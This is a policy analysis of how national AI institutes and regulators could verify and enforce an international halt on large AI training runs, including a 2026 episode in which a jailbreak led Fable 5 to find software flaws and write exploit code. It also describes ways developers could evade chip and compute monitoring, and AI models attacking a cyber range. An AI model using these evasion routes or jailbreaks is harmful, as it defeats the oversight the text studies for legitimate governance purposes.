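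Even these figures rely on what states report about themselves, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025. Some governments said they lacked staff and expertise or that the people who knew the subject had left. The OPCW reviews draft laws and trains officials. That year it also ran an "Influential Visitors Programme" to persuade four decision-makers from one country that their parliament should pass a bill.

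A halt treaty could start with far fewer laws because only a few countries have large numbers of AI chips. But the MIRI draft requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100s, and a cluster that size would fit in a small room almost anywhere. A company that wanted to avoid the rules could ship its chips to a country that had named an authority but passed no law for it to enforce.

### Nuclear accounting

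States with safeguards agreements have to keep a running account of their nuclear material. The formal name is a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, and an office such as a nuclear regulator usually runs it. The office divides each plant into zones and requires the operator to record everything that enters or leaves a zone. It reports changes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occurred. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory and compares it with the books:

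material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a zone starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, so its records show 90 kg. If the operator finds only 89.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount of plutonium from which a bomb could be made, so a single gap of 0.8 kg is tolerable if it lies within the usual measurement error. Ten such gaps in the same direction would be alarming because they would add up to 8 kg.

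The IAEA uses the state's accounts but also checks them. The standard agreement requires it to consider how good the national system is and avoid duplicating that system's work unnecessarily, but also to make independent measurements and observations. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh some of the items, and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A good national system saves the IAEA a lot of work, because inspectors who trust the bookkeeping can check a smaller sample.

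Independent checks also help when a national authority is honest but ill-informed. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The government said it hadn't known. It made the disclosure while preparing for a new agreement with the IAEA that required broader declarations, so the stricter rules helped it learn what its own scientists had done.

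Much of this would carry over to AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy, and several of them treat chips much like fissile material. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they have serial numbers and don't need to be weighed. But diverting plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, while a chip used in a forbidden training run stays in its rack and looks the same as before. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy without anything going missing.

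A halt authority would therefore need both a register of chips, which it could model on nuclear practice, and a record of what the chips had computed, for which nuclear accounting offers little guidance. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful where it fails, and this one shows which part of the job would need new methods. Electricity metering may be a better model for recording computation, because a meter must run continuously and nobody can reconstruct a missed reading by inspecting the wires.

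### Auditing the regulator

An international body could also leave companies to national regulators and check how well those regulators do their job. Robert Trager and others proposed this in 2023 under the name jurisdictional certification. Their international organisation would set standards for national oversight of civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them, but would not license or inspect individual companies. Certified countries could restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones and refuse to sell them chips.

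Civil aviation has worked roughly like this for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments on matters such as their aviation laws, their licensing of pilots and airlines, and whether they employ enough qualified inspectors. It cannot ground an airline, so the pressure comes from individual countries, which control access to their own airspace. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator judged that Mexico's regulator no longer met international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, so they had a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

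This arrangement would make the institutes' position easier, because foreign auditors would examine a regulator's staff, budget and files and would seldom need to see a company's code or models. The international body could stay small. Each country could also organise its authority in its own way, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, provided the results met the standard.

Certification suits ordinary safety rules better than a halt. A government normally wants its airlines to be safe, and an audit checks whether it is competent to make them so. Under a halt treaty, other states would also fear that a competent government was hiding a project of its own, and an audit of its licensing procedures would not reveal one. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so military projects would need a separate arrangement. Auditors would visit every few years at most, but a developer using a large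 data centre can break the limit in a day or two. Certification could still be a useful addition, because it would help an inspectorate decide how far to rely on each national authority, much as the IAEA does with national nuclear accounting systems.

### A data centre with 20,000 chips

Suppose that a company runs a data centre with 20,000 H100-class chips in a country that has joined a halt treaty. The treaty uses MIRI's limits, so training above 10²² operations needs approval and training above 10²⁴ is illegal. During a large training run, a chip of this kind performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, some 40% of its rated speed. The whole site therefore performs

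20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and reaches the illegal level after

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

After 21 minutes, it passes the level that needs approval. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips run at half their rated speed in a faster, less precise number format. An H100 would then perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the 35 hours would fall to 14.

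The next table applies this speed to the reporting periods in existing treaties and in the MIRI draft. The last column gives the number of training runs, each as large as the treaty allows, that the site could complete before a report was due to the authority or the inspectorate.

| Reporting or notice period | Longest delay | Operations in that time | Runs of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a routine inspection at an ordinary chemical plant | 120 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
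| Monthly nuclear accounting report | about 61 days | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 42 |
| Update of the chip register in the MIRI draft | 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 62 |
| Yearly chemical declaration, for an activity on 1 January | about 15 months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | about 310 |

Yearly or even monthly declarations therefore can't catch a breach in time. They can show where the chips are and who owns them, but someone has to approve each large training run beforehand and monitor it while it runs.

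**Registration.** The company gives the national implementing authority the site's address, its owner and the serial number of every chip. Officials compare the list with customs records and the chip maker's sales, then visit the site and count the chips. They also ask the electricity company how much power the site uses. Twenty thousand chips need roughly 30 megawatts, including cooling, so a site that registers that many but uses 50 megawatts may well contain unlisted chips. This work mostly requires customs officers and auditors, so an AI safety institute would have little to contribute.

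**Declaration.** The authority adds the site to the national declaration and sends the updated declaration to the international secretariat, perhaps through the foreign ministry. The secretariat compares it with that of the country that exported the chips. If the exporter has declared 20,500 chips and the importer 20,000, both countries' authorities have to look for the missing 500.

**Request to train.** The company now wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal maximum, which would take about 17 hours. It submits its code, a description of its data and an estimate of the compute. The authority needs AI specialists for this step and would probably ask the institute for help. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text the model learns from. A model with 10 billion parameters and 8.3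 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹⁰ × 8.3 × 10¹², or about 5 × 10²³ operations, so the company's estimate is plausible.

The specialists must also examine the training method, because a new algorithm could make a small run dangerous. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to verify that permitted runs use only approved methods, such as those on a fixed list. Once the specialists are satisfied, the authority forwards the request to the treaty organisation's American and Chinese inspectors.

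**Inspection.** An official from the national authority escorts the inspectorate's staff, who are already in the building, while they read the meters, examine the seals and count the chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

The company replaces chips that break. If the site started with 20,000, received 500 and sent 450 away for disposal, it should have 20,050. The inspectors find 20,010. The 40 missing chips could perform more than 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the danger is not immediate. They are still more than the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites, so the authority asks the police and customs to trace them.

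**Discrepancy.** The training run causes a more urgent problem. After 18 hours the chips are still working at full load, although the approved run should have ended. In another 17 hours the site will reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The company says that the run crashed after nine hours and that its engineers restarted it from the beginning. If so, the second attempt will end about 26 hours after the first began, and the two together will have used 7.6 × 10²³ operations, which exceeds the company's permit but not the treaty's limit. If the explanation is false, the engineers may be training a larger model than they declared.

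Someone who can read training logs has to judge the explanation within hours, possibly at night. An institute's staff could look for the restart in the logs and compare the saved versions of the model. If other governments didn't trust the institute, a laboratory approved by the treaty organisation could do the same work.

The authority should probably order a pause before it has the answer, if national law allows it to. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they can resume a paused run later and lose little except some idle time. But a run that goes past the limit produces a model that its owner can copy and hide. The drafters should also decide in advance whether a failed attempt counts towards the limit, to avoid a dispute after every crash.

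**Report abroad.** The authority tells the secretariat about the overrun and the missing chips. If another party raises a concern, the MIRI draft gives the state five days to explain. That is little time for a diplomatic reply, which the foreign ministry would probably write using the authority's findings and the institute's analysis. The site could perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in those five days, so its chips would have to stay off or under close watch until the matter was settled. If the company lied, the case goes to a prosecutor.

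A government may prefer to settle the matter quietly with its own company, especially if the company is important to the economy. The inspectorate should therefore have its own meters at the site and be able to send the readings to headquarters without going through the national authority. It can then check the authority's report against readings it already has.

### The duties, and which ones the institutes perform

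The checklist below compares the duties from these treaties and the data centre example with the work of a typical institute in late 2026. Institutes perform two of the thirteen duties and parts of three others, and nearly all of this work is scientific. The European Commission, a member of the Network, is an exception because its AI Office also enforces the EU's rules on AI models.

| Duty | Office that would normally lead | Do the institutes do it today? |
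|---|---|---|
| Enforce a criminal ban | Police and prosecutors | No |
| Register data centres and count chips | National implementing authority, with customs | No |
| Collect compulsory declarations from companies | National implementing authority | No |
| License training runs | National implementing authority | No |
| Check the technical content of a request to train | AI specialists | Partly: they examine models, but companies don't need their approval to train |
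| Enter and inspect sites by right | National implementing authority | No |
| Escort foreign inspectors | National implementing authority | No |
| Test models and analyse technical evidence | AI specialists | Yes, with the developer's consent |
| Agree on methods of measurement with other countries | AI specialists | Yes, through the Network |
| Protect confidential information | Every office involved | Partly: they protect companies' secrets, but handle no treaty declarations |
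| Act as contact point for other governments | Foreign ministry or national implementing authority | Partly: on scientific matters only |
| Order a pause | National implementing authority or a court | No |
| Report breaches to the treaty organisation | National implementing authority, with the foreign ministry | No |

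## Who can legally order an AI developer to stop

Most AI safety institutes can test a model but have no legal power over the company that made it. An institute that finds a dangerous capability can warn the developer and its own government, but the government needs a law that lets it act. As of December 2026, few governments have one. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the European market, and South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop breaking safety rules. Britain, Japan and the United States have no AI law that grants such a power, but in June 2026 the US government forced two leading models offline with a letter based on export law.

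These powers mostly cover models that companies offer to customers, but a halt treaty would have to stop training, which happens before a company has a model to offer.

### Britain's unfinished promise

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. It has no founding statute and no legal right to see a model, so it tests what developers agree to show it. That access can be extensive. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the institute was one of several internal and external testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

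In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The government had published no such bill by the end of 2025, and Parliament does not appear to have passed one since.

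Even a strong British law would mainly reach Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Parliament could bar OpenAI and Anthropic from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not bar them from training one in America.

### American agreements, also voluntary

The American centre, still called CAISI in the summer of 2026, worked on the same basis. By July it had carried out more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had about 30 staff and had received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. These figures come from *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* by Rasser (2026), who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

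On 2 June President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence or permit. The most sensitive part is testing what models can do in cyber-attacks, and Bullock writes in *Lawfare* that the National Security Agency, not CAISI, heads that voluntary programme.

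Ten days later the same administration made Anthropic apply for a licence.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble in Washington.

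On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. He said military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

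Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts".

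Anthropic also complained that applying the same standard to every company would in effect stop all new releases, because nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A government could therefore use such a standard to bring about something close to a halt on releases without announcing one.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes Lutnick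 as saying that the company also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity.

The government did not need a letter to get OpenAI to limit a release. In the last week of June, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

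A halt authority would want companies to comply this quickly. In the data centre example above, a site with 20,000 chips passes the treaty's limit after 35 hours, and Anthropic turned off its models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. But Lutnick had not told Anthropic to stop training anything, and the company's American employees could go on using the two models and building the next one.

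### CAISI's part in it

Nobody has shown that CAISI examined Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter. The nearest thing to evidence is the July testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. His answer shows that CAISI was responsible for assessing the model, but not whether it had done so by Friday afternoon. If the scramble lasted 24 hours, CAISI could have made a quick check at most.

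CAISI's part in ending the order is clearer. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with an order that shut the model down because of a weakness in them. But Anthropic is the only source for this finding, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have one weakness that worries an intelligence agency.

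A cabinet secretary made both decisions. CAISI gave technical advice on the second and possibly on the first. The UK institute had also tested the safeguards, but no British official had any say in whether British users kept access to the model.

Kessler also told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. An ordinary application for an export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. An "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence, can skip that step. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the spring and that some people would call the order retaliation, though his own argument doesn't rely on that theory. A foreign government asked to trust American enforcement of a treaty might suspect such a motive, and it would have no way to check if the order came in a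 secret letter.

### Whether access to a model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If a company lets a Brazilian engineer read controlled source code in its California office, the law treats this as exporting the code to Brazil.

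A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a server and receives an answer, but never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology itself stays in the country.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's position novel and uncertain. Its main argument starts from the department's own rules, which since 2016 have treated a technology as released only when it is revealed to someone, not when that person merely has potential access to it. The department had also told companies in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Mayer Brown points out that these opinions were still on the department's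 website and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be odd if it already had that power.

The government's best reply is that access to a model may eventually give away much of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make running software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

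The letter's scope was also a problem. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to everyone who isn't American. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia, might have been an alternative. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

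Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave the government this power, and that courts should expect Congress to clearly authorize the executive before it decides a question this important. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never have to rule on them.

Even if the government won, export law wouldn't cover most of a halt. Access to the weights probably counts as a release, so the department could bar foreign researchers from working on a model, which would badly disrupt a laboratory that employs many of them. But it couldn't use the same law to stop Americans in America from training a larger model that stays there.

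### Rasser's review agency

Rasser treats the June episode as two failures. The government had no trusted way to find out whether Amazon was right, and no suitable power to act if it was. Congress would have to fix both. With a tester but no new authority, officials would still have to rely on unsuitable laws, and if they had the authority but no tester, nobody would have checked the basis for their orders.

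He proposes a new agency, set up by statute, with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would serve fixed terms and its budget would have legal protection. In the ordinary case it would review a model during the 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute threat, it would follow an emergency procedure:

1. Within 72 hours, the agency checks the specific claim against what it already knows about the model from the ordinary review.
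2. If the claim holds up, it issues a temporary order.
3. Independent experts validate the finding.
4. Within 30 days of the order, the agency publishes a written decision, which a court can review. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses.

The order should be proportionate to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, and a more serious one might mean that only certain customers keep access. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order like the one Anthropic faced.

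The obvious objection is that companies or a president would capture the agency. Rasser answers that a form of capture already exists, since in June a company's private report led to a worldwide shutdown without any public record. He would add several independent evaluators and conflict-of-interest rules, and use public funding instead of industry fees. His answer is reasonable for companies but weaker for presidents. Fixed terms protect the agency only as long as the White House respects them, and officials of the centre, now CAISSI, have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

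Allied governments would join in stages, first recognizing each other's security evaluations, then agreeing on common tests and, much later, aligning their export controls. Rasser would start with the Network's ten members and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allied companies would avoid a separate review in every country, and allied governments would learn more about the American models they depend on.

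This design seems sensible for ordinary regulation, but a halt would require at least three changes to it. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout, and a halt would have to shift it to the developer. His 72 hours are quick for a dispute about a released model but slow for training, because the site with 20,000 chips would perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, twice the limit in the MIRI draft. He also wants allied recognition partly to keep China from setting the standards, whereas a halt treaty would need China as a party.

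### Bills in Congress

Congress is discussing whether to give the testing centre a basis in law and, separately, whether to give somebody the power to block a model.

The first is further along. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress had allowed for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not in itself let it give orders to a company.

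A compulsory test can still have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and a government could weaken it by leaving posts unfilled.

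Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked the Senate for compulsory standards and independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. The talks between the parties had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

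Three more proposals had appeared by 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act by three House members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. None of the three is law, and in September Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time to slow AI development (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

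A company would also not need a release licence to train a model far above any treaty limit and use it internally for research. This gap matters more for a halt than for consumer safety.

### Europe's AI Office

The EU's law goes further than that of any other member of the Network. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document what the models can do and, for the most powerful ones, to reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, according to another Just Security article. Those duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles enforcement.

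The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and its access may include the source code. Under Article 93 the Commission may then ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

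So one member of the Network can order a model off the market, with a clearer legal basis than Lutnick had. The power was four months old in December, and there is little record of its use. It also covers only the European market, so an American developer could withdraw from Europe and carry on at home.

The Act also gives the Commission no way to stop training. It exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and it may learn this before training ends. A halt would need this kind of compulsory notice, but the Commission has no power to refuse permission once it is notified.

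### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the country's institute a legal basis, but only as a research body. The science ministry has the power to investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Companies must manage the risks of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to make a large developer cancel a training run. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

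Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and it expects them to cooperate.

| Place | Can the institute compel a test? | Who could order a model off the market? | Who could stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Nobody under an AI law | Nobody under an AI law |
| US | No | The commerce secretary, on doubtful legal grounds | Nobody with a clear power |
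| EU | Yes, through the AI Office | The Commission | Nobody under the AI Act |
| South Korea | No, but the ministry can investigate | The science ministry, if the company breaks the law | The science ministry at most, and only for a breach of the Act |
| Japan | No | Nobody under the AI law | Nobody under the AI law |

### A switch without an outside hand

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an internal halt order. If a training run stopped as quickly, the site with 20,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁰ more operations, far too few to matter under any of the treaty limits.

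Only OpenAI can routinely order its own training runs to stop. The commerce secretary could write another letter about foreign persons, and a judge could issue an injunction in a well-founded lawsuit. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but its law doesn't let any official end a training run. CAISSI could only ask a company to stop. A halt statute could close this gap fairly cheaply by naming an official whose stop order a company must treat like one of its own, and by requiring every large developer to have a switch for stopping training and to test it regularly.

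### Powers for the institute, or a partner that has them

A government that wants its institute to play a significant role in a halt can give it legal powers, as ControlAI proposes, or pair it with an agency that has them. The German interest groups object that an institute with enforcement powers would lose the companies' cooperation, and this concern has some merit. An engineer who notices something odd in a model may call a friendly scientist at the institute, but would probably call the company's lawyers first if the scientist could shut down the project.

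The events of 2026 suggest that people exaggerate the danger that legal powers will discourage voluntary cooperation. After the Commerce Department shut down two of its models, Anthropic offered the government more access than before, including earlier tests, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic had already been cooperating for nearly two years and wanted its models back. But Kessler openly acknowledged the incentive to cooperate when he told Congress that companies know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. There is also some support from Europe, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, knowing that the Commission would be able to fine them a year later, although Meta refused to sign.

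Anthropic asked for such a law in its statement of 12 June, which said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Companies seem to object more to unpredictable government power than to government power itself. For the same reason, Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for export orders to follow the same standards as the rest of AI regulation.

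All this evidence comes from places that no large developer can realistically leave. Anthropic can't cut ties with the American government, and few companies would give up the European market. A smaller country's institute has less leverage, and could well lose its access to developers' models if it started issuing orders.

Pairing the institute with a separate regulator avoids most of the problem if the institute also gets a legal right to see models. American aviation works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The Federal Aviation Administration has those powers. Congress has also barred the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less reason to hide things from the board. An AI institute with the same rights would no longer depend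 on goodwill for basic access, and the scientists who talk to a company's engineers would not be the people who punish the company.

The handover from the institute to the ministry is the weak point, because the ministry may delay acting on an alarming finding. The statute should therefore require the company to pause a run as soon as the institute certifies that it has probably passed the limit, without waiting for the ministry. If the ministry wants the run to continue, it should have to give written reasons.

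## What the institutes can measure and what a halt must check

An institute can certify that a training run has exceeded a treaty limit only if somebody knows what the chips have been computing. Institutes seldom study this. They mostly test finished models, and none of the topics AISI lists for the Network's joint work concerns chips or data centres. Under a halt, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether researchers are continuing banned work.

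### How inspectors could check that nobody is training

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

- Did the owners of declared models train and run them in the way they reported?
- Do those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
- Have the owners of known data centres accounted for all their computing?
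- Has anyone hidden a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Institutes work on the question about properties whenever they test a model for dangerous abilities. They have little experience with the rest.

**Finding and counting chips.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, while a developer may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Governments could start immediately with registers, physical counts and cameras if they admit inspectors. The work needs customs officers, auditors and people who know how data centres operate.

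Later, chips could report their own location by answering coded messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because those 10 milliseconds cover the round trip. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Designing and attacking such chips is work for hardware security specialists.

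**Accounting for computing time.** Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. The 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 694,000 of them, or 4.8%, so the company must account for more than 95% of the month before inspectors can rule out a single illegal run. If ten such sites could work together on one model, their combined unexplained share would have to stay below 0.5%.

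Inspectors also need to know that the records are true. They could pick stretches of the declared work at random and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If 5% of the records were false, 60 random samples would include at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

This method is attractive because a large site needs the same number of samples as a small one. But it assumes that a repeat exposes every false record, and Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool the repeat as an open research problem. Rival states would also have to build the trusted data centre. The method needs engineers who have trained large models, and the better-funded institutes employ some.

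**Monitoring the hardware.** Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data the chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors would give a rougher check. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

They also favor a simpler idea, slowing the connections between groups of chips. Each group of 128 chips would keep fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could still send text to users, which takes only a few bytes per word. But it would make training a 10-billion-parameter model across many groups impractical, because the groups would normally exchange about 20 gigabytes at every step. A single group would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations. Better methods of distributed training could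 weaken this protection by reducing how much data the groups have to exchange. This work would need network and electronics engineers.

Inspectors can interview a company's staff separately and look for inconsistencies, and governments can protect and reward whistleblowers. Both methods have long been used and need no new technology. They may also be the best way to find banned research, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard or on a handful of unregistered chips. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Trained investigators should conduct the interviews with an AI researcher who can tell when a technical answer makes no sense.

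Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone can use them, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get round the devices until researchers have made substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore depend heavily on in-person inspections of data centres and on interviews.

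Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a halt would have to cover much smaller ones. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 16 times the limit in the MIRI agreement. The agreement would also monitor clusters only slightly larger than 16 chips. Methods that work well on large projects may be too expensive or too imprecise for clusters that small.

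| Method | Skills it needs | Does a typical institute have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Customs, auditing, data centre operations | No |
| Location reports from chips | Chip design, cryptography | Rarely |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Experience of training large models; a trusted data centre | Some of the engineers, but not the data centre |
| Monitoring devices and slow links | Electronics, networks, tamper-proofing | Rarely |
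| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Investigation, law, AI research | AI research only |
| Tests of a model's abilities | Evaluation, cyber security, biology | Yes |

Baker and colleagues think the institutes could help develop these methods by funding research and joining pilot programmes. An institute with good hackers could also attack the monitoring devices to find their weaknesses before a hostile state does. These tests would have to include attacks by AI models, since the UK institute has just shown how good the latest ones are at breaking into protected systems.

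### The UK institute's hardest test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate systems for corporate, management and research accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines. The institute built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

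Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route that the institute had planted for models to find. Each model started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. Its only instruction was to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research systems, which is a scrambled form of the password.

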